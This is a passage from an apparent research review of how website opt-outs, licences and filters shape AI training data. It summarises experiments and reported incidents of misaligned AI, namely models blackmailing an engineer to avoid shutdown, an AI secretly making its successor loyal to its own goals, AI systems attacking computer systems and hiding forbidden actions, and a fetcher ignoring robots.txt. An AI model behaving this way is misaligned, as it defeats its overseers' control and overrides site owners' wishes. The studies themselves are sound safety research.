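Lawenda measured the error in Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose registry publishes all its domain names. A random sample of 10,000 names yielded 7,787 reachable sites, of which 4.30% opted out. The rate for Slovak sites on the Common Crawl list was 2.94%, about a third lower. Of the sites missing from the list, 2.75% barred CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the sites on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

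The blind spot also inflates the share of opt-outs that come from platform defaults. Shoptet's default does not bar Common Crawl's crawler, so its shops stay on the list, while sites whose owners wrote a stricter file drop out. Defaults accounted for 30% of Slovak opt-outs in the random sample, compared with 71% on the list. The 30% figure is the better estimate for Slovakia, and the Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason. Files written for a single site made up 47% of the sample's opt-outs, but not all of these reflect an owner's decision. A check of such files on the five national lists classed 43% as generated by software.

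The 2024 audit is probably less affected by this error, because Common Crawl collected most of the pages behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma before there were any AI crawlers for site owners to refuse.

Popularity explains most of the remaining gap between Lawenda's low opt-out rates and the high rates for news sites. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out, compared with 0.70% of all German sites on the full list. The share of text a developer loses will fall between those rates, depending on how much of its corpus comes from popular sites.

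Some site owners try to refuse crawlers but fail. Cui and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular domains in April 2024 and found 74 in which the owner had typed an asterisk where the rule needs a slash. Common software treats this as permission to visit everything. Another 1,583 domains completely barred one of two crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, but gave the other full access. The academic publisher Elsevier, for example, barred GPTBot but admitted CCBot, which collects pages for an archive that AI companies also use.

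Sites' written terms also often conflict with their robots.txt files. Cui and colleagues identified 98 sites whose published policies ban AI training. Only 43 fully blocked GPTBot, and 18 gave full access to all 13 training-related crawlers the team checked. FineWeb, a widely used open training set built from Common Crawl, contains 197,151 pages from sites with such policies. Longpre and colleagues found that about half of the tokens in their three training sets came from sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use, roughly eight times the share restricted by robots.txt.

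Many of those restrictions are general bans on automated copying, which owners may have written without thinking of AI. Lawenda estimates that at most 0.1% of ordinary websites in any of the five countries have terms that specifically refuse AI training or data mining.

### Do crawlers obey?

An opt-out changes a training corpus only if developers respect it. The most direct test is to build a website, refuse a crawler and read the server's log. Liu and colleagues tried this with 24 AI crawler names but could test only eight, because some crawlers never visited and some names are only labels for expressing a preference. Seven of the eight obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and crawlers from Amazon, Apple and Meta, while ByteDance's Bytespider did not.

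Smaller operators obeyed robots.txt much less often than large companies did. Liu and colleagues also observed 23 crawlers belonging to third-party assistant apps. One fetched the file and obeyed it, while 20 never fetched it.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied a broader range of bots and found that compliance varied between kinds of bot and fell as the instructions became stricter. A crawler that obeys a request to slow down may still enter a folder it was told to avoid, so the measured compliance rate depends on the instructions used. AI bots complied moderately, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' summary, and some of the apparent violations came from impostors using a compliant crawler's name. A company can therefore be wrongly blamed on the basis of server logs.

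Cui and colleagues examined models instead of logs. They chose websites that barred the crawlers of several AI developers and picked sentences that a Google search found nowhere else. They gave each model one sentence at a time and asked for the next. Gemini 1.0 Pro produced a close match to the original for 112 of 1,796 sentences (about 6%), and GPT-4o mini did so for 65.

These matches are weak evidence that any crawler broke a rule. For the commercial models, the prompt included words from the real next sentence, which makes a close match more likely. All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023, three months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so developers could have collected many of them before the owners refused. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the text may also have come through a licence or a data vendor. Their experiment gives stronger support to the conclusion that a refusal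 does not undo earlier copying.

Their test of ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT's page fetcher, was cleaner. ChatGPT-User visits pages when they are needed to answer a user's question, whereas GPTBot collects training data. In March 2025 the team disallowed ChatGPT-User from one folder of their own website and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. The log shows that the fetcher read robots.txt and opened the forbidden page in the same second. Liu and colleagues had found that the same fetcher complied with robots.txt.

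Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, asked AI services about pages on two websites of their own and matched each answer to the server's log. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page visits. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it. Both sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment could show which fetchers check robots.txt but not whether Anthropic's would have obeyed a refusal.

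Company policy probably accounts for part of the change. OpenAI used to promise in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would honour robots.txt, but it now says the rules "may not apply" because a person starts each visit. Anthropic makes no such exception, and xAI does not address the question in its documentation. Nobody expects a browser to read robots.txt, so OpenAI's position is defensible if the fetcher resembles one. But a browser shows the page to the reader, while the assistant reads it and writes an answer that may leave the reader no reason to visit. Chen and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a fetched page to answer other people's questions, which a browser does not do.

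The studies disagree partly because they tested different programs, at different times, against different standards of obedience. For training data, the tests of GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot matter more than those of assistants. However, pages that an assistant fetches can also become training data, because they can end up in conversation logs and some companies train on those logs. A refusal also does not reach every existing copy of a page. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested 18 chatbots and found that robots.txt largely failed to keep a site's content out of their answers once search engines had indexed it.

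How much refusals skew a corpus also depends on how many the developer honours. In the worked example, misinformation rose from 13% to 26% of the sites when the developer honoured every refusal. If it honoured only half of them, chosen at random, misinformation would make up about 17%. Developers who honour more refusals therefore have more reason to check what their corpus is missing.

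## Models trained without the refused data

The most direct way to find out what refusals cost is to train the same model twice, once with the refused pages and once without them. A Swiss team did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025). They call the difference in test scores the data compliance gap. For a test $T$,

$$\text{gap}(T) = \text{score}_T(\text{all pages}) - \text{score}_T(\text{refused pages removed}),$$

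so a positive gap means that respecting refusals made the model worse at that test.

### One model, with and without the opted-out sites

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a large set of English web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They checked the sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 and dropped pages from sites that barred all crawlers or at least one of eleven named AI crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages dealt mainly with news, science and technology, or health. The remaining corpus looked much like the original, with slightly smaller shares of news articles and science pages and a slightly larger share of personal blogs.

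The team then trained models with 1.5 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. One used the full corpus and another the filtered corpus. For a third, they also left out every page from 1,158 listed news publishers, to imitate a future in which the whole news industry refuses. This removed roughly another 4% of the tokens.

| Test | Score from guessing | Full corpus | Opted-out sites removed | Listed news sites removed too |
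|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Social IQA (people's motives and reactions) | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

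Fan and colleagues conclude that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the filtered model has the higher average only when Winogrande is included. Without that test, the model trained on the full corpus scores higher, by 41.4 to 41.1. All three models did little better than guessing on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so those tests could hardly have detected a loss. MMLU and HellaSwag are better evidence, because the models scored clearly above chance on both and the filter made no difference.

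Another set of tests, called Pinocchio, sorts factual questions by the kind of knowledge they need. The filtered model was worse at facts from tables, lists and databases, and was more easily fooled by claims altered to mislead a language model. Fan and colleagues suspect that the excluded science and medical sites had supplied many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model recognise false claims. The idea about newspapers fits the web measurements, in which reputable news sites refuse far more often than misinformation sites do. It fits less well with the results of the model trained without any of the listed news sites, which did no worse on political claims or on facts that had changed over time.

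The filtered model was trained on as much text as the other one, because the filtered corpus still held about 4.5 trillion tokens and the experiment used a small fraction of them. The result therefore measures the effect of changing the text's composition. A developer that trains on every page it can find would also have 8% less text and would have to repeat some of what was left.

Training every variant from scratch takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried a method that needs less. They trained a model on filtered text and put refused pages back only for the last stretch, when the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. They tested news pages, medical pages, and mathematics and science pages separately. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, the medical pages raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0.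 Scores on another test of health and science facts rose from 44.5 to 46.9. News and mathematics pages barely changed the PubMedQA score, which suggests that the medical text itself caused the improvement.

But the difference is small. On PubMedQA's standard test set of 500 questions, 1.6 points is eight more right answers. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, adding the same medical pages lowered the score slightly, from 57.4 to 57.0. The refused medical sites also held about ten times as much text as the refused news sites, and the team added pages in those proportions, so news may have had no effect because there was so little of it. Still, a gap in specialised medicine would matter most to somebody like the man who asked a chatbot about his father's rare disease.

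### Copies that the filter missed

Fan and colleagues also investigated why losing so many newspapers did so little damage. They searched both corpora for pages that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three of the refusing sites.

| Refusing site | Matching pages in full corpus | Matching pages in filtered corpus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
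| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

The New York Times had refused, but blogs and other sites had republished its articles without barring crawlers. Medical Xpress, by contrast, republishes other people's text itself. One of its matching pages carried a Stanford press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which an Australian health site had also posted. Removing Medical Xpress doesn't remove the press release, and there is no obvious reason it should. The remaining matches with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were mostly passages its users had quoted from elsewhere.

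Respecting refusals reduced performance only slightly, partly because the refusals did not work very well. Three-quarters of the matching pages were still in the training data, so a newspaper that refused could still have its reporting used to train the model. If the EU built the fingerprint registry that its study recommended, developers could find and remove many of these copies, which might widen the data compliance gap.

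The team tried to measure what knowledge the model lost from the Times by asking 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in its articles. The model trained on the full corpus scored 28.9% and the filtered model 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. The team interprets the gap as a loss of specific knowledge. That seems too strong, because in the longer training run a model given the refused news at the end scored 30.1% and one never given it scored 30.2%. The filtered model did copy slightly shorter passages from the articles.

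These models were small, and the effect could be larger or smaller in bigger ones. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise text more readily, so they may lose more from missing pages, but the differences on Pinocchio shrank with longer training. The text was in English, and the opt-outs date from January 2025, so more owners may have refused since then. Even the "full" corpus lacked pages from sites that already barred Common Crawl's crawler.

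The experiment did not test values. Social IQA was the closest test, and the filtered model did no worse on it, but a model that predicts how a cruel remark will make someone feel can still make that remark.

### Apertus

Researchers at the same Swiss institutions applied this filter to full-sized models. Apertus, which they released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus v1 Technical Report*, describe how they applied new refusals to old copies of the web:

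1. They ranked websites by how much text each had contributed to two large web corpora, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. They fetched each site's robots.txt in January 2025, where the site was still online.
3. If the file barred AI crawlers, they deleted the pages it covered from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they had no file for a site, they kept its pages.

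A newspaper that first refused in 2024 could therefore withdraw an article that Common Crawl had copied in 2015, but a refusal by a site too small to make either list had no retroactive effect. The filter removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. The project page, also called *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, offers lists of more than 487,000 English domains and 333,000 in other languages that restrict AI crawlers, so other developers can apply the same filter without fetching the files again.

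The Apertus team's quality filter removed much more text than the 8% lost to refusals. For 20 widely used languages, the team kept only the third of pages that a quality classifier rated highest, and later in training only the top tenth. They also removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages from their general web text. Nobody could trace a difference in behaviour between Apertus and another model to the refusals, because the toxicity filter also selected text by the attitudes expressed in it towards race, religion, gender and violence.

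Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests, and that it sometimes beat models whose makers publish the weights but not the data. This is good evidence that developers can train a large and useful model while respecting refusals. It doesn't show how much respecting them reduced the model's performance, because the team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model on the unfiltered text.

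Apertus 1.5, from October 2026, adds images and audio. Xu and colleagues again honour refusals retroactively, but they continued training from the weights of the first version. If a site first refused in the summer of 2025, its pages would stay out of the new data, but the first Apertus may already have learned from them. This is the temporality problem that Pistilli and Trevelin described.

For MINT-1T, Xu and colleagues chose the exclusion rule, which removed about 2% of the data, over the allow-list, which would have removed about 96%. The allow-list relied on a database built from text corpora, which probably explains why the database lacked so many of the sites in an image collection. A developer could fetch the missing robots.txt files before deciding, although most site owners would still have expressed no view.

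The Apertus team also trained the models on a published charter of values after pretraining. If omitting the refused pages had slightly shifted the models' outlook, this later training could have hidden the shift.

### Corpora of text that anyone may reuse

Some developers instead collect only text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled English text for *The Common Pile v0.1* and used it to train two models called Comma. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) did the same across many languages in *Common Corpus*. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus built by a publicly funded Dutch project, and Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) compiled *The German Commons*.

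| Corpus | Size | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes from 30 sources | Research papers, code, patents, government and court records, books from before 1929, Stack Exchange, wikis, transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos |
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | Government and legal documents (407 billion), code (283 billion), old books and newspapers, scientific papers, Wikipedia |
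| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 36 billion Dutch tokens, 207 billion English, 48 billion German and Danish, 232 billion code | Council papers, court rulings, archives, public-domain books |
| German Commons | 155 billion tokens | Historical newspapers (47%), books and other cultural text (35%) |

Ordinary web pages are scarce in all of these datasets because few pages carry a clear licence. Van Oort and colleagues searched seven Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licences, the most common kind of open licence, and found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch text. After they removed pages whose licences restrict reuse and domains they had not verified by hand, only 37 million words remained. Langlais and colleagues also found little overlap between Common Corpus and ordinary training data. When they compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, less than 2% of the pages appeared in both.

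To test their openly licensed text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion weights, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on their text scored higher on every test than those trained on three earlier openly licensed corpora, including Common Corpus. The FineWeb model scored higher than theirs on most tests, but theirs did better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Their model did significantly worse than the FineWeb model on HellaSwag, on CommonsenseQA and on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do practical things with physical objects.

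The full Comma models have 7 billion weights. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was especially strong at code and again weak on HellaSwag and PIQA. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2. The models they were compared with date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests.

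The amount of data is the harder limit. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to use some sources up to 16 times, well past the point where Ettinger and colleagues found that repetition stops helping. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus is large enough only for small models. The scores below compare their model, which has 1.2 billion weights, with others of roughly its size. Guessing would score 50 on each test, and the training budgets differ.

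| Test | Common Corpus model | Gemma 3 1B | XGLM 1.7B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBLiMP (grammar in many languages) | 79.7 | 79.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| XStoryCloze (the right ending for a short story) | 52.6 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 51.7 |
| XCOPA (everyday causes and effects) | 54.1 | 59.3 | 57.4 | 51.8 |

The Common Corpus model handles grammar well but is poor at predicting how a story about ordinary people should end. Comma has the same weakness, but milder. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which their corpus has little of.

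The Fan experiment shifted the mix in the opposite direction, with a slightly larger share of personal blogs after the sites that refused were dropped. Bloggers rarely opt out, but they also rarely attach an open licence, so a rule that requires a licence excludes most of the writing that an opt-out rule would keep. The carers' forum in the earlier example would presumably be missing from all four corpora for the same reason. Much of the data that a licence rule excludes is therefore alignment-relevant.

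Van Oort and colleagues publish no test scores with their corpus. They want a model that explains documents it is given, so they care less about how many facts it remembers, and they accept that the public corpus has little recent information. To train the model, they added about 25 billion Dutch tokens under agreements with news publishers and other partners. A project that insists on permission can thus get modern journalism by asking for it, although it can't then publish the data.

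### Whether an open licence is consent

A licence to reuse a text is not quite an agreement to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues concede that people who chose an open licence may not have had language models in mind, but argue that most open licences cover use "in all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". On this view, the author has agreed to uses they could not foresee, like a patient who gives broad consent to future research, but without an ethics committee to review each project.

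This reply deals with copyright only if the developer can keep to the licence's conditions. Many open licences require users to credit the author. A dataset can list its sources, but tracing a chatbot's answer back to the pages behind it is still a research problem. Wikipedia's licence also has a share-alike condition, which requires anyone who adapts the text to release the result on the same terms. Nobody has settled whether a model counts as an adaptation. Van Oort and colleagues assume it could, so they leave Wikipedia out and use sentences generated from Wikidata, a database of facts that has no share-alike condition. The other three corpora include Wikipedia.

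The teams also disagree about which licences to trust. Websites often post other people's work under an open licence without the right to do so, a problem known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues rejected two large collections, the OpenAlex catalogue of scientific papers and the video transcripts of YouTube Commons, because they could not be confident that the copyright holders had chosen the licences. Common Corpus and the Dutch corpus use both collections, and machine translations of YouTube transcripts supply 17% of the Dutch text in the latter. Gienapp and colleagues began with 112 billion German tokens from Common Corpus and kept 70 billion after applying stricter rules on licences and quality.

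A licence and a refusal can apply to the same text. People who answer questions on Stack Exchange license their answers for anyone to reuse, but the network's robots.txt bars AI crawlers. Fan and colleagues therefore removed its pages, while the Common Pile and Common Corpus include its answers from copies that the licence allows. Fan and colleagues also removed the site of BioMed Central, an open-access medical publisher.

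The licence seems the stronger signal here in copyright terms, because it comes from the author, while the platform's file may reflect only the platform's commercial interest. Neither is very good evidence of what the author wants. A programmer who posted an answer in 2010 could not have known about chatbots, although somebody who picks an open licence in 2026 almost certainly knows about them. A developer who cared about consent could give recent licences more weight, but this would make the corpus even smaller.

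Nobody is left to ask for consent to use a newspaper from 1890. A copyright licence also does not provide consent from the people a text describes. The Dutch corpus contains more than 750,000 court documents that the courts publish openly, and the parties to a divorce or bankruptcy had no say in their publication.

### Old books and official prose

In 2018 the American legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that copyright pushes developers towards legally safe text, and that such text is skewed, for example towards old books and official documents. The contents of these corpora largely support her argument, most clearly in languages other than English.

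The German Commons is clearly skewed towards the past. Newspapers and cultural works make up 82% of the corpus, and most of them are historical. Its largest newspaper collection covers 1671 to 1994. Scientific text makes up only 0.5% of the corpus. A model that learned medicine from it might be able to repeat a doctor's 1905 account of the island disease but not describe how the disease is treated today. In the GPT-NL corpus, public-domain books and old newspapers make up about three-quarters of the English text.

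About two-thirds of the Dutch text comes from councils, parliaments, courts, ministries and official journals, based on the token counts that van Oort and colleagues publish. Municipal council papers alone supply 39%. English is better supplied because it has large modern sources with open licences, such as Stack Exchange, research papers and software discussions. A rule that requires a licence for everything therefore disadvantages speakers of smaller languages more.

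Developers can reduce the skew by changing how often they use each source in training. Kandpal and colleagues reweighted their sources because the largest, such as patents, are so unlike ordinary writing. Reweighting doesn't add new text, however, so a corpus with almost no recent German newspapers will still lack them.

Toxicity is the only values-related trait anyone measured in the finished text. Gienapp and colleagues ran a classifier over about 385,000 paragraphs and scored each from 0 to 7 for hostility or harm in five categories. No paragraph scored above 3, and in the average category about 95% of paragraphs scored 0. Violence had the highest share of non-zero scores, at 14%. They conclude that the corpus contains minimal toxic content.

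The result is reassuring about crude abuse but leaves Levendowski's claim mostly untested. Gienapp and colleagues took up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source, so a small collection of court rulings counted as much as a large newspaper archive. They also did not score ordinary German web pages the same way, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether legally safe text is more or less toxic than those pages.

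Langlais and colleagues built a toxicity filter because writing from 80 or more years ago often does not meet modern ethical standards. Van Oort and colleagues found a lot of harmful content in the Dutch archives. They kept those collections for their historical value, added a warning for future users, and plan to use risky collections less often in training. Neither team reports how including the old text affects a model's attitudes.

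The evidence on dialect is even more limited. Gienapp and colleagues say that standard German crowds out Swiss, Austrian and Low German varieties, but they did not count these varieties. Licences may not be the only cause. The Dutch team noticed that its language filter could score dialect as "less Dutch" and discard it, so it adjusted the filter for each collection.

None of the four teams measured political or moral viewpoint. Gienapp and colleagues suspect a Western Protestant slant, because researchers have found one in other German language resources. They did measure tone, and rated 80% of all paragraphs and 92% of news paragraphs as neutral. They take this as protection against biased sentiment in a model. But tone is a poor guide to opinion. A newspaper of 1905 could report the punishment of colonial subjects in even language, and a sentiment classifier would probably mark it as neutral.

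## Experiments on how training text shapes a model's values

When Fan and colleagues left out pages from sites that refuse AI crawlers, their model lost almost no general knowledge. Their tests could not have detected a change in conduct, such as a greater readiness to deceive users. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the values of a model trained on a consent-filtered corpus and one trained on the unfiltered text. Researchers could draw on existing materials for this test, since Kandpal and colleagues have released their openly licensed corpus and the Swiss team has released its lists of domains that refuse crawlers.

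The closest evidence on the effects of consent rules comes from studies of training text that was changed for other reasons. Some researchers removed or added text about AI and measured how the models behaved. Others measured whose names and dialects disappear when developers filter out abusive and badly written text.

### Changing the text about AI

The web has many stories about machines that lie to people and resist shutdown. A model trained on them may learn that AI systems typically behave this way, and do the same when a developer's prompt gives it the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, with misalignment meaning acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying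 only the text about AI.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating other pages. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

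The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one example, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The team held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to situations the documents did not describe.

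The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. A model that guessed would score about 50.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
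| Bad examples added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

In models that had not yet been post-trained, filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 31%. This is the best available evidence that removing text can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. The filter removed about as much text as the refusals in Fan's experiment did, but nearly all of it was on the subject being tested. Refusals remove some of the pages on many subjects, so their effect on any one kind of behaviour would probably be smaller.

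Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. An extra 1% of text containing good examples reduced misaligned answers to 9%, and to 6% on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

On a personality test, the filtered model chose answers associated with narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy more often than the model trained on ordinary text. Its answers were close to random, and Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Removing bad examples may therefore not be enough to teach a model good behaviour.

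### What remained after post-training

The team next gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 percentage points to 4, and from 18 to 5 on the held-out questions. The benefit was still about 10 points when the team began the prompt by telling the model that it was an AI assistant. The team trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so nobody knows how much two identical runs would differ, and the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

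The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining ended up giving misaligned answers 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the baseline model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). A model trained early on plenty of text showing undesirable behaviour may learn to represent that behaviour more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. If so, filtering out such text could make a model harder to correct.

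Timing seems to matter too. When the team added bad examples only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the model gave misaligned answers 74% of the time before post-training and 46% afterwards. The explanation from toxicity research is also incomplete. The model trained on bad examples throughout improved sharply early in midtraining, while its data still included them, and the team could not explain why.

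Developers tend to save their best text for the last stages of pretraining. If text seen late in training has more influence on a model's behaviour, a refusal by a site that supplies such text could matter more than the site's share of the corpus suggests.

The post-training was also simpler than a commercial developer's. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and seeking power. The Allen Institute's own Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights had about ten times as much pretraining text and fuller post-training. It gave misaligned answers 15% of the time without any of Tice's added documents. Ordinary development can therefore reduce misaligned answers on this test nearly as much as adding good examples did.

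Post-training can also erase values that a model learned earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers used documents in midtraining to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. This compassion survived later training on coding examples better than it survived training on general helpfulness. Whether a change in pretraining text has a lasting effect on a model's values may thus depend on later training, even when that training is unrelated to those values.

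### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has studied the same problem in much larger models. In earlier tests, AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. Almost all the safety examples for Claude 4 were ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model was working on its own with tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

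The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in the test, with responses in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

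Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did better on the audit. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misaligned behaviour on the original test to about 1%, a result that had taken about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The result depended on the quality of the responses. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

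Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The evidence on fiction is mixed. Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and found them much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Kutasov and colleagues found that stories helped, but they used more capable models, and their stories described a character's reasons and feelings. Either difference could explain why their stories helped, so it is hard to predict whether a model would behave differently if novelists withheld their work from training.

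The Anthropic experiments only added text, so they cannot show how a refusal of consent would affect Claude. They do suggest that pretraining text matters most in situations that safety training does not cover, and that a developer could offset a harmful gap in its training data with a fairly small amount of well-written text if it knew about the gap.

That would be difficult to check with a single test. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Alignment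 and distrust*, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment.

Poor generalisation makes Tice's results harder to apply. A model that picks the aligned answer to a two-option question may still misbehave when it has tools and a long task. A consent-filtered model could also match an unfiltered one on every published test but behave differently in an untested situation.

### Whom other filters remove

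Developers already remove much text because it looks abusive or badly written, and researchers have studied which groups of people this removes from the data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl and used Wikidata to identify the gender and origin of the people named on them. A filter based on a widely used list of obscene words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters meant to reduce harm make vulnerable groups even less visible in training data, and that women are affected most.

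Most of the harm filters tested slightly reduced women's share of the people named in the text, but the two quality filters increased it. One quality filter, which selects pages similar to those recommended on Reddit, removed 44.6% of the sentences naming Western men and 33.1% of those naming Western women. Women made up 21.5% of all the people named in the original sample. Going by the removal rates, the word list used as a harm filter would reduce their share to 21.2%, while this quality filter would increase it to 24.7%. A developer who uses both could end up with a larger share of women than in the raw web pages.

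Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They found that most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language. One of the corpora, C4, exists with and without a filter based on a list of blocked words. The filter reduced the number of documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language from about 447,000 to about 281,000, a drop of 37%, but removed only about 8% of all documents.

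These counts are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The imbalance still affects how to interpret Fan's experiment, which started from FineWeb-Edu. Only 0.0009% of documents in that corpus carried the label, so there were hardly any such documents left for refusals to remove.

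Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are programs that block harmful prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, a filter based on a list of obscene words flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people, 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people and 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The last figure does not mean that the filter would remove almost all text about Central Americans, because it excludes sentences that no filter flagged. Another filter, based on a list of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people.

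Two students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The team deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the error rate in ordinary use could be lower.

The audit also shows why a harm filter cannot replace consent. Meta's guardrail, Llama Guard, flagged as unsafe some of the sentences that had passed all four filters, and 69% of these flags were for privacy or intellectual property. Filters for insults and obscenity would presumably keep the patient's name in the article about the rare disease.

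None of these studies trained a model on the filtered text, so they show whose writing the filters remove but not how a model would then treat those people. Consent filters could affect different groups, because they select text by owner instead of by vocabulary. But both kinds of filter can unintentionally remove a group's writing, even when the rule has a reasonable purpose.

### When careful news sites refuse

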